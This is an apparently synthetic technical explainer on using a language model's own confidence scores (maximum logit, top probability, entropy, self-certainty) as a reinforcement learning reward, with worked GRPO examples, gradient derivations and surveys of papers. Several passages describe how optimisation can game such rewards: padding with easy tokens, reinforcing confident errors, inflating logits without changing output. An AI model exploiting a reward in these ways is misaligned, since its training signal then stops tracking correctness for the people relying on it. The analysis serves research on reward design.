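# Model confidence as a reinforcement learning reward: maximum logit, maximum softmax probability, entropy and their side effects

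## How can a model's confidence be used as a reward?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers use "confidence" to describe only how these scores are distributed. Confidence is high when one token scores far above the rest and low when dozens score about the same.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a rule scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the model, from a person's preference, an answer key or software tests. A confidence reward comes from the model's own output scores instead. Papers also call it an intrinsic reward, a certainty-based reward or internal feedback. Most experiments use open models of roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and code, so their results may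 not carry over to larger models or other tasks.

### From raw scores to a finished answer

Suppose the prompt is "What is 3 + 4?" and the model has so far written "The answer is". Shrink its vocabulary to three tokens, "7", "8" and "12", with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

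$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then draws a token at random using these probabilities, so it writes "7" about two times in three and "12" about one time in eleven. It adds the token to the text, computes new logits for the next position, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. A complete response sampled this way during training is called a rollout.

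The same step yields several measures of confidence, including the largest logit, the largest probability, and the entropy, which reflects how spread out the whole distribution is. Another measure is the average log-probability of the tokens the model sampled, computed after the rollout finishes. This average is −0.41 for a "7" and −2.41 for a "12", and a value nearer zero means more confidence. The examples below use this average because it is convenient.

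### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Policy-gradient methods adjust its weights θ along this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\right]$$

The term on the right, the gradient of the log-probability of rollout *a* given prompt *q*, is the change in the weights that would make that rollout more likely. It is multiplied by the advantage Â, so a positive advantage raises the rollout's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the source of the reward from the optimiser that turns it into an update. Because of this separation, a programmer can easily replace the answer key with a confidence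 score and leave the rest of the training code alone.

Most work on confidence rewards computes the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate a rollout's expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead samples a group of rollouts for one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a rollout gets the result as its advantage. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question, while *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidence rewards, sampled 8.

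This invented example uses a group of four answers. The confidence reward is an answer's average log-probability, and the correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Rollout | Average log-probability | Answer | Advantage from confidence | Advantage from correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | wrong | +1.34 | −1.00 |
| B | −0.4 | right | +0.45 | +1.00 |
| C | −0.6 | wrong | −0.45 | −1.00 |
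| D | −0.8 | right | −1.34 | +1.00 |

The confidence rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.224, so rollout A's advantage is (−0.2 + 0.5) / 0.224, or +1.34. Within the group, the update most strongly raises the probability of A, which is wrong, and most strongly lowers the probability of D, which is right.

If the gaps between the four confidence scores were a hundred times smaller, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any differences to a standard size. Trivial differences in confidence can therefore drive full-sized updates. If all four answers were wrong, the correctness rewards would all equal their average and the model would learn nothing from the group, but the confidence rewards would still differ, so training would favour some wrong answers over others.

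### The penalty for drifting

A policy trained on an imperfect reward may find responses that score well for bad reasons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a KL penalty when the reward comes from a learned model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they match. The training objective becomes

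$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the starting point of the run, and β sets the strength of the pull back towards it. PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term, which leaves the advantage calculation untouched.

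At ordinary settings, the penalty slows the drift much more than it limits where the drift could end. If the reward for each response stays fixed, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the total to 1. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses this known solution in its analysis. The rewards for rollouts A and D differ by 0.6, so with β at 1, the odds of A against D rise by a factor of 1.8. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, they rise by a factor of about 3.3 million. Zhang and colleagues used an even lower value, 0.005. Real runs do not reach this solution, since each update goes only part of the way, and GRPO's rescaling changes the effective size of the reward.

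### Why confidence is attractive, and what it has to get right

Confidence is attractive as a reward mainly because it needs no labels. Correctness rewards need a reference answer or a test for every problem, and He and colleagues argue that these rewards become prohibitively expensive as training scales up, and increasingly unreliable once models match or surpass human experts in a field. Measuring confidence takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes its logits to generate text. Confidence is also available at every token, whereas a correctness check usually gives one result at the end. In practice, the common methods lose much of this detail because they sum or average the token scores and pass GRPO one number per rollout.

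Confidence is useful as a reward only if confident answers are more often right. Yang and colleagues attribute two conditions to Agarwal and colleagues, who in 2025 trained language models to reduce their own entropy. The model must already give useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems at hand. If the second condition fails, an overconfident policy may reinforce its own errors, as *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with few labels, warns.

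GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, so confidence is a useful reward only if the more confident attempts at a question are also the better ones. A correlation between confidence and correctness across a whole test set doesn't establish this, because it might arise from the model being confident on easy questions and hesitant on hard ones. In the group of four above, the more confident attempts are not the better ones, and the reward would not reveal this.

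Calibration is a stricter property than correct ranking. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The model may state its confidence in writing, or the confidence may be computed from its output scores. A model that gives 0.9 to answers that are right 60% of the time and 0.7 to answers that are right 40% of the time is badly calibrated, but it still ranks its answers in the right order, which is all a confidence reward needs. People who rely on the model often need calibration too. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using confidence to decide which tasks to pass to a human expert or a stronger model. Yang and colleagues caution that neither sequence log-probability nor entropy is a probability of being correct unless it has been calibrated or tied to outside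 evidence.

### Alone, added or subtracted

Many designs fit one template, a weighted sum of a correctness reward and a confidence score. What separates them is the weights.

When the weight on correctness is zero, confidence is the only reward, and the model trains on questions without reference answers. The success of training then depends entirely on the ranking assumption.

When correctness and confidence both have positive weight, the reward still depends on the answer key, and confidence adjusts it. Adding the two rewards in the example with equal weights changes the advantages of A, B, C and D to −0.45, +1.34, −1.34 and +0.45. Training now pushes both right answers up and both wrong ones down, which is an improvement on confidence alone. But it pushes A, the confident mistake, down less than C, the hesitant one, because a plain sum rewards confidence even in a wrong answer.

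Designers can also subtract confidence, or equivalently reward entropy, to maintain exploration, so that the model keeps sampling varied attempts, including ones it currently considers unlikely. Training on correctness tends to lower entropy by itself, as Zhang and colleagues note, and GRPO has nothing to compare when a model's rollouts are all alike. Subtracting confidence from correctness in the example gives −1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and +1.26, so the confident wrong answer now gets the largest penalty and the unconfident right answer gets the largest reward. Some methods, such as ACE, which Yang and colleagues cite, penalise confidence only where the answer is wrong. The correctness term is still essential. When *ETR* (2026), a study of shorter reasoning, tested a reward that simply maximised entropy, the model produced responses of the maximum length with accuracy near zero.

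### Detached and differentiated rewards

A correctness reward is a plain number, and changing the model's weights does not change the answer key. A confidence reward is different, because it is itself a function of the weights. Write it as c_θ(y) for a rollout y. The full gradient of its expected value then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[c_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[c_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, c_\theta(y)\right]$$

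The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. A method that uses only this part treats the confidence score as a fixed number, and its reward is detached. Programmers implement this with a stop-gradient, which evaluates a quantity at the current weights and holds it fixed during differentiation, as *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes for a penalty coefficient. A method that uses the second part, with or without the first, has a differentiated reward.

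A detached reward raises or lowers the probability of whole rollouts. It can teach the model to write different things, including text that is merely easy to predict, because early tokens in a rollout get credit for confident tokens later on. The second part of the gradient sharpens the model's predictions at each position while holding the text fixed, and it can change the probabilities of tokens the model did not sample.

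The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since expanded) compares two methods from Agarwal and colleagues. EM-FT treats token entropy on text the model has generated as a loss and minimises it directly by gradient descent. EM-RL uses negative entropy as the reward in a policy-gradient algorithm. Papers often call both methods "entropy minimisation", but a result for one may not hold for the other.

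### Before 2025

The idea is two decades older than its use in language models. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio trained a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They maximised the usual likelihood on the labelled examples minus λ times the entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled ones, which pushes the boundary between classes away from regions where data are dense. They stated that this helps only if the classes are well separated. Over 75 artificial set-ups, using the unlabelled data reduced the average error by a fairly small amount, from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had every label.

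In their most instructive test, they deliberately broke the assumption by drawing the true class boundary through the middle of each cluster of data, so that confidence was misleading. The method did no harm, because cross-validation chose a λ close to zero. But cross-validation tunes settings on held-out labeled examples, so it can't be used without labels.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapted trained image classifiers to corrupted or unfamiliar images without using labels. It adjusted a small set of weights, under 1% of the total, by gradient descent on the entropy of the predictions, so in the terms above the objective was differentiated. The paper justified this objective by showing that low-entropy predictions had lower error rates on a corrupted image set. Error on ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of corrupted photographs, fell to 44.0%, from 49.9% for a baseline that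 only re-estimated normalisation statistics. Minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most probable, so *Tent* optimised shared weights over batches of images. Even with this safeguard, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% on the hard shift from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

In later work on image models, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Entropy Enigma* that entropy minimisation improves accuracy for a few steps and degrades it after many. The decline does not happen in every run. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reported no collapse in Tent's accuracy over 256 consecutive batches, though this was on one small benchmark and a fairly short stream. Low entropy is also a poor guide to which solution a run has found.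 In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), two runs of a related method that differed only in their random seed ended with nearly the same entropy (0.247 and 0.241) but accuracies of 45.1% and 34.6%.

Language-model researchers began seriously studying confidence as a reward in 2025. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) rewarded an answer when other sampled answers had the same meaning, and Agarwal and colleagues rewarded low entropy. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform on average.

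## What do maximum logit, maximum softmax probability and entropy measure?

A confidence measure reduces all the logits at one step to a single number, and each measure keeps different information about them. The comparisons here hold the model fixed, with no training. For a vocabulary of V tokens with logits z and softmax probabilities p, the three main measures are

$$M=\max_i z_i \qquad p_{\max}=\max_i p_i \qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

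The maximum logit M can be any real number. The maximum softmax probability, or top probability, ranges from 1/V, when all tokens are equally likely, to 1. Entropy H ranges from log V, when all tokens are equally likely, down to 0, when one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. For example, two equally likely tokens have an entropy of about 0.69 nats.

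Softmax preserves order, so the token with the maximum logit also has the maximum probability. But the two measures can rank two steps differently by confidence. Suppose a four-token vocabulary has logits (10, 10, 0, 0) at one step and (4, 0, 0, 0) at another. The first step has the larger maximum logit, 10 against 4, but two tokens share nearly all the probability equally, so its maximum probability is only 0.50 and its entropy is 0.69 nats. The second step has a maximum probability of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.26 nats. The first step is therefore more confident by maximum logit but less confident by the other two measures.

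### Shifting and rescaling the logits

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by e^c, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^c e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_i$$

Adding a constant c to every logit raises the maximum logit by c but doesn't change the softmax probabilities or anything computed from them, including the top probability and the entropy.

| Logits | Maximum logit | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
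|---|---|---|---|
| Tie: (10, 10, 0, 0) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Tie, minus 8: (2, 2, −8, −8) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Peak: (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Peak, plus 10: (14, 10, 10, 10) | 14 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Peak, doubled: (8, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

Subtracting 8 from every logit in the tie makes its maximum logit lower than the peak's, which reverses their order, but the model's output probabilities stay the same.

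Multiplying the logits by a constant generally changes all three measures. Doubling the peak's logits reduces its entropy to nearly zero. Doubling the tie's logits raises its maximum logit to 20 but barely changes its maximum softmax probability or entropy, because the two equal logits stay equal. Rescaling is common because samplers divide the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) treats the top probability at a temperature of 0.7 as a separate baseline from the ordinary one. At that temperature the peak's top probability is 0.99 instead of 0.95, so a reported confidence is hard to interpret without the temperature used to compute it.

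### Where top probability and entropy disagree

With two tokens, top probability and entropy always rank steps by confidence in the same order. With more tokens, they can disagree, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, the distribution (0.6, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133) has a higher top probability than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), but it also has higher entropy, 1.11 nats against 0.69, because its probability is spread over four tokens instead of two.

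The gap can be much wider in a real vocabulary. If the top token has probability 0.6 and there are 150,000 tokens, the entropy can be as low as 0.67 nats, when one other token has the remaining 0.4, or as high as 5.44 nats, when the 0.4 is divided equally among all the other tokens.

Low entropy guarantees a high top probability. Entropy, H, is the average of −log p over tokens drawn from the distribution, and the most likely token has the smallest −log p, so the top probability is at least e^(−H). An entropy of 0.1 nats implies a top probability of at least 0.90. When the vocabulary is large, a high top probability gives a much weaker guarantee of low entropy.

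### Self-certainty, the closest relative of maximum logit

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compared four published confidence rewards, none of which is the maximum logit. The closest of the four is self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. At one step, it is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution U to the model's distribution:

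$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)=\sum_{j}\frac{1}{V}\log\frac{1/V}{p_j}=-\log V-\frac{1}{V}\sum_j\log p_j$$

To write this in terms of logits, take the logarithm of the softmax formula, which gives log p_j = z_j − logsumexp(z), where logsumexp(z) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. Averaging over the vocabulary turns the last term into the mean logit minus logsumexp(z), so

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{logsumexp}(z)-\mathrm{mean}(z)-\log V$$

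Jin and colleagues print both terms of the probability version of self-certainty with the wrong sign, so the measure as written would fall as the distribution became more concentrated. The values they report are positive, as they should be under the correct formula, so the error is probably only in the text.

The link to maximum logit comes from applying the same logarithm to the most likely token, which gives logsumexp(z) = M − log p_max. Self-certainty at one step is therefore exactly

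$$M-\mathrm{mean}(z)-\log V-\log p_{\max}$$

For a peaked distribution, p_max is close to 1 and the last term is close to 0. Self-certainty is then approximately the maximum logit minus the mean logit, minus a constant that depends only on vocabulary size. Adding a constant to every logit raises the maximum and the mean equally, so self-certainty does not change.

The tie has a logsumexp of 10.69 and a mean logit of 5, and log 4 is 1.39, so its self-certainty is 4.31. The peak's self-certainty is 4.05 − 1 − 1.39, or 1.67. Self-certainty and maximum logit therefore rank the tie higher, while top probability and entropy rank the peak as more confident. Adding the same constant to every logit cannot reverse the self-certainty ranking, because self-certainty depends only on the probabilities.

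The tie scores highly because self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including those the model would almost never write. Two of the tie's tokens are far below the tied ones, and their tiny probabilities have large negative logarithms. If one of the peak's three zero logits drops to −10, the maximum logit stays at 4 and the top probability barely changes, from 0.95 to 0.96, but self-certainty rises from 1.67 to 4.15. A token with a probability of exactly zero would make it infinite. In a vocabulary of 150,000, nearly every token is an implausible continuation at any given step, so self-certainty mostly measures how far the typical implausible token is below the most likely one.

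Entropy compares the same two distributions in the opposite order, a contrast that *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* also draws. KL(p‖U) equals log V − H, so ranking steps by low entropy is the same as ranking them by high KL(p‖U). This divergence weights each token by the model's own probability, so each very unlikely token contributes almost nothing. Papers may describe both self-certainty and negative entropy as "distance from uniform", but the two measures rank the tie and the peak in opposite orders.

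### What the measures were for

Researchers first used these scores to decide when to distrust a classifier. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether the maximum softmax probability could identify a classifier's mistakes and inputs from outside its training distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the maximum softmax probability as a general-purpose baseline that is still hard to beat.

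Hendrycks and Gimpel's main metric was AUROC. For detecting mistakes, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gets 50%. Using the top probability as the score gave an AUROC of 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on a set of small photographs in ten classes and 87% on a similar set with a hundred classes. But the top probability was badly misleading when read as a literal probability. The digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average top probability of 86% and random noise 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. They also tried the KL divergence between the softmax output and the uniform distribution, and its detection results correlated highly with those of the top probability.

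*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) argued that the maximum softmax probability works poorly when there are many classes, because some of them look alike. A classifier that knows many dog breeds may split its probability among several of them when it sees an ordinary dog. The top probability is then low, even though the image is familiar and only the breed is in doubt. The paper proposed the maximum logit instead, because it stays high when several classes fit.

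Classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, detected unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 85.2% using the top probability and 87.2% using the maximum logit. For Places365, a set of scene photographs in 365 classes, the figures were 76.0% and 85.8%. With only ten classes, the two scores were almost equal (90.08% and 90.22%), which fits the explanation. But much of the Places365 gain came from artificial images. AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of scene types the classifier had never seen.

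In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) criticise the maximum logit for ignoring every other logit and the softmax score for ignoring the logits' absolute size. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, they report that the softmax score generally separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than the maximum logit does, the reverse of the 2019 result. They propose using the average gap between the top logit and each of the others as a score. Over K classes, this equals the maximum minus the mean, multiplied by K/(K − 1). When the vocabulary is large and the distribution is peaked, it is nearly the same as self-certainty up to a constant.

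They then improved the score by dropping most of the low logits, which in their data overlapped heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images and mainly added noise. Self-certainty includes all the low logits, so it could have the same problem, though their evidence comes from image models with far fewer classes than a language model has tokens. Their proof that the gap score beats the softmax score assumes a temperature above 2(K − 1), far from the temperatures near 1 at which people usually sample language models.

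Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) compared the top probability with the maximum logit in language models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They gave chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded both scores at the token that stated the chosen letter. The top probability predicted correctness better in 10 of the 12 open models, with an average AUROC of about 64% against 62% for the maximum logit. The largest gap was in Llama 3 70B, at 81.7% against 72.6%. The maximum logit did better in Mixtral 8x7B and SOLAR 10.7B.

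The difference from the ImageNet result may come from what a tie means in each task. When a classifier gives two similar breeds nearly equal scores, the image is still familiar, and maximum logit is rightly unaffected by the tie. A multiple-choice question has only one right letter, so a tie between two letters is a reason for doubt. Open-ended text contains both kinds of tie, and none of these measures can distinguish a harmless near-tie between "so" and "therefore" from an important one between "7" and "8" in a calculation.

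### Do raw logits record the strength of evidence?

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, make a stronger case for using logits directly. They argue that training accumulates evidence in the logits and that softmax then discards its strength. They imagine one model that has seen a question three times, with a different answer each time, and another that has seen it 3,000 times, with the same three answers in equal proportion. Both models give each answer a probability of one third. In a real example, a Llama 2 model asked to name a US president gave its most likely first token a probability of only 0.377, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the model knowing many correct answers.

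Their method treats the largest K logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions and becomes more concentrated as its parameters grow. One score, for the uncertainty among the candidate tokens, is the expected entropy under this distribution. Another, for the model's lack of knowledge, is

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z_k+1)}$$

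where the sum runs over the K largest logits, so higher logits mean less uncertainty.

However, softmax discards very little. Since log p_i = z_i − logsumexp(z), the log-probabilities are the logits shifted by a common constant, which preserves every difference between them. A model with more experience of a question might well push wrong answers further below the right ones, turning logits of (2, 2, 0, 0) into (10, 10, 0, 0). The probability of each unlikely token would then fall from 0.06 to about 0.00002. The top probability would rise only from 0.44 to 0.50 and so show little of the change, but that is a limitation of using one probability instead of the whole distribution.

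The claim therefore depends on the offset carrying information. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Their formula gives an uncertainty of 0.05 for the lower pair and 0.033 for the higher one, and the difference comes entirely from the offset. Subtracting 20 from the lower pair gives (0, −2), which cannot be the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution because those must be positive. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeats the argument about lost evidence and replaces negative logits with zero, which would leave the shifted pair with no evidence.

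Ma and colleagues reply that training does constrain the offset. They rewrite the usual cross-entropy loss as a loss from evidence-based learning plus a term that penalises large logits. But the two parts still add up to the original loss, which doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability minus its target, and these differences sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the loss never directly pushes all the logits at a step up or down together.

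A counterexample is also simple to construct. In most language models, the last layer computes each token's logit by multiplying the model's internal state by a row of weights for that token. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits at a given step equally, but the shift varies from step to step. The altered model assigns every text the same probability as the original model does, but its maximum logits can rank steps in a different order. Maximum logit therefore depends partly on how the weights happen to represent the model's predictions.

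In a given trained network, the offset may still be stable enough for the maximum logit to be useful. Plaut and colleagues found that it did better than chance in most of their tests. Liang and colleagues observed that mean logits were often similar for familiar and unfamiliar images. When the mean stays roughly constant, the maximum logit ranks inputs in almost the same order as the maximum minus the mean, so the offset has little effect on the ranking.

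Ma and colleagues' own results are good but do not settle the question. They tested six Llama models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Their score predicted correct answers with AUROCs of 70% to 80%, beating entropy, the strongest alternative for every model, by 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points. However, the score multiplies two uncertainties together, and both depend on the spacing of the top logits as well as their height. Subtracting the mean of all the logits at each step, before selecting and scoring the top ones, would show how much of the gain comes from the offset, but this test would need a new way to turn negative values into evidence.

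The energy score has the same weakness, since it also shifts when a constant is added to every logit. At a temperature of 1, it equals −logsumexp(z). Because logsumexp(z) exceeds the maximum logit by −log p_max, the energy score is, apart from its sign, a smoothed version of the maximum logit.

### Two more measures

The top-two gap is the most likely token's probability minus the second most likely token's. Jin and colleagues call it probability disparity. It is 0 for the tie and 0.93 for the peak, and it ignores how the remaining probability is divided. The gap is 0 for the even split and 0.47 for the leader with stragglers, so it ranks them in the same order as top probability does.

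Unlike the measures above, sequence log-probability, which the GRPO example used in its averaged form, depends on which tokens the model actually draws. At the peak, the most likely token has a log-probability of −0.05, and each other token has −4.05. The average over many draws is −0.26, which is minus the entropy. One sampled token's log-probability is therefore a noisy estimate of negative entropy. This explains why Jin and colleagues call its average over a response "trajectory-level entropy", though the value for any one response can be far from the true entropy.

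### From one step to a whole response

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its sampled tokens, and its logarithm is the sum of the token log-probabilities. Both fall as a response gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the log-probability of a 100-token response is −5.1, and that of a 1,000-token response is −51. Dividing by length gives −0.05 in both cases, so most methods use an average.

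Averaging removes the automatic penalty for length, but easy text can then raise the score. Suppose a response has 10 hard tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and 90 easy ones with 0.99. Its log-probability sums to −7.8 and averages −0.078. Padding the response with 100 more easy tokens lowers the sum to −8.8 but raises the average to −0.044. Published methods differ in whether they sum or average. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* describes EM-RL as using the sum of token entropies, whereas Jin and colleagues averaged all four measures they compared.

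The result also depends on whether we average the probabilities or their logarithms. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average probability of 0.7, the same as four tokens at 0.7 each. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.52 for the first response and 0.7 for the second, because a single improbable token lowers the average more on a logarithmic scale. Papers also define perplexity differently. Kang and colleagues compute it from the probabilities of the sampled tokens, while *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* defines it as the average of −log p_max. The two definitions carry the same information only when the model always writes its most likely token.

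Kang and colleagues tested several of these averages as a way to pick the best of many answers, without training the model on them. They sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a recent mathematics benchmark and chose the most confident response from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Self-certainty was the only measure whose accuracy kept improving up to 64 responses. The others, including entropy and perplexity, levelled off or declined after 16, and they tended to give longer responses higher scores. Perplexity also tended to give high confidence scores to responses that never reached an answer, many of which had become repetitive.

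The experiment did not test maximum logit or top probability, so it does not show whether self-certainty works well because it resembles maximum logit. On the MATH dataset with 64 samples, choosing the response with the highest self-certainty gave 56.7% accuracy, which was better than taking the first valid answer (49.1%) but worse than a majority vote (63.4%).

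## What does each measure reward when a policy is optimised for it?

A confidence measure that ranks a fixed model's answers well can still be a poor training target. An optimiser makes whatever change raises the score fastest, even if that change has little to do with the answers. For the three main measures, that change depends on whether the reward is differentiated or treated as a constant, and the two versions can push the same token in opposite directions.

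### Differentiated rewards

Take one step with logits z, and let k be the top token. Raising one logit changes every probability, since they still have to add up to 1. A token's probability p_i changes at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) as its own logit rises, and at the rate −p_i p_j as another token's logit z_j rises. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses these derivatives to track how single updates change entropy. They give the gradient of the top probability directly. For negative entropy, the chain rule gives the sum over j of (log p_j + 1) times the derivative of p_j. The +1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero. Let **1**[i=k] be 1 when i is the top token and 0 otherwise. The gradients with respect to logit i are then

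$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}=\mathbf{1}[i=k]\qquad\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_i}=p_k\left(\mathbf{1}[i=k]-p_i\right)\qquad\frac{\partial(-H)}{\partial z_i}=p_i\left(\log p_i+H\right)$$

The table applies these formulas to the peak, the doubled peak and a near-tie with logits (10.1, 10, 0, 0). It also includes self-certainty, whose gradient Zhang and colleagues derive as p_i − 1/V.

| Differentiated reward | Top logit, peak (4, 0, 0, 0) | Top logit, doubled peak (8, 0, 0, 0) | Leader, near-tie | Runner-up, near-tie |
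|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top probability | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.249 | −0.249 |
| Negative entropy | 0.197 | 0.008 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| Self-certainty | 0.698 | 0.749 | 0.275 | 0.225 |

Top probability and negative entropy both have a maximum, and their gradients shrink as the model approaches it. The gradient of top probability with respect to the leading logit is p_k(1 − p_k), which shrinks exponentially as that logit's margin over the others grows. The gradient of negative entropy with respect to logit i is p_i times the gap between that logit and the probability-weighted average logit. When all the other logits are equal, the negative-entropy gradient for the leading logit is the top-probability gradient multiplied by the margin, or about 4 × 0.049 and 8 × 0.001 for the two peaks. This product still approaches zero because the margin grows only linearly.

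The maximum logit and self-certainty both have no upper bound. The gradient of the maximum logit stays at 1 however confident the model is. The gradient of self-certainty with respect to the top logit approaches 1 − 1/V as confidence grows, where V is the vocabulary size. This limit is almost exactly 1 for vocabularies of realistic size.

At the near-tie, rewarding top probability pushes the leader ten times as strongly as rewarding low entropy, so it would quickly settle the choice between "7" and "8" in favour of whichever happened to be slightly ahead. With only two plausible tokens, the entropy gradient on the leader is p₁p₂d, where d is the gap between their logits. This gradient is zero at an exact tie, because lowering entropy gives no reason to prefer either token. It is still weak when the gap is small, and is strongest at a gap of about 1.5, where the leader has a probability of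 about 0.82. The push from top probability is strongest when the gap is smallest.

Rewarding negative entropy also pushes up every token whose probability exceeds e^(−H), which can be several at once. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, it pushes the first two up (0.133 and 0.070) and the last two down (−0.097 and −0.105). Rewarding top probability pushes only the first token up (0.24) and pushes the runner-up down hardest (−0.14). A model trained on negative entropy would therefore tend to discard unlikely options first and choose between the likely ones later.

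In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a differentiated entropy reward, averaged over the tokens of sampled responses. They chose the training prompt for which the model's success varied most between attempts, and report that such prompts give the largest entropy gradients. Prompts that the model always answered correctly or always wrongly had little entropy left to remove, which is consistent with the gradient shrinking as confidence rises.

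### Raising the maximum logit without changing the output

The entries of the maximum-logit gradient sum to 1 over the vocabulary, whereas those of the other three gradients sum to 0. With four tokens, the maximum-logit gradient (1, 0, 0, 0) is the sum of a common part, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and a remainder, (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). The remainder sharpens the distribution, while the common part raises every logit equally and so does not change the probabilities.

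In a large vocabulary, the common part is tiny for each token, but an optimiser changes shared weights, not the logits directly. Each logit is the dot product of the model's internal state and that token's row of weights, so the gradient of the maximum logit with respect to the internal state is the top token's row. If all the rows have a large component in common, moving the state along it raises all the logits together, which increases the reward without changing what the model writes.

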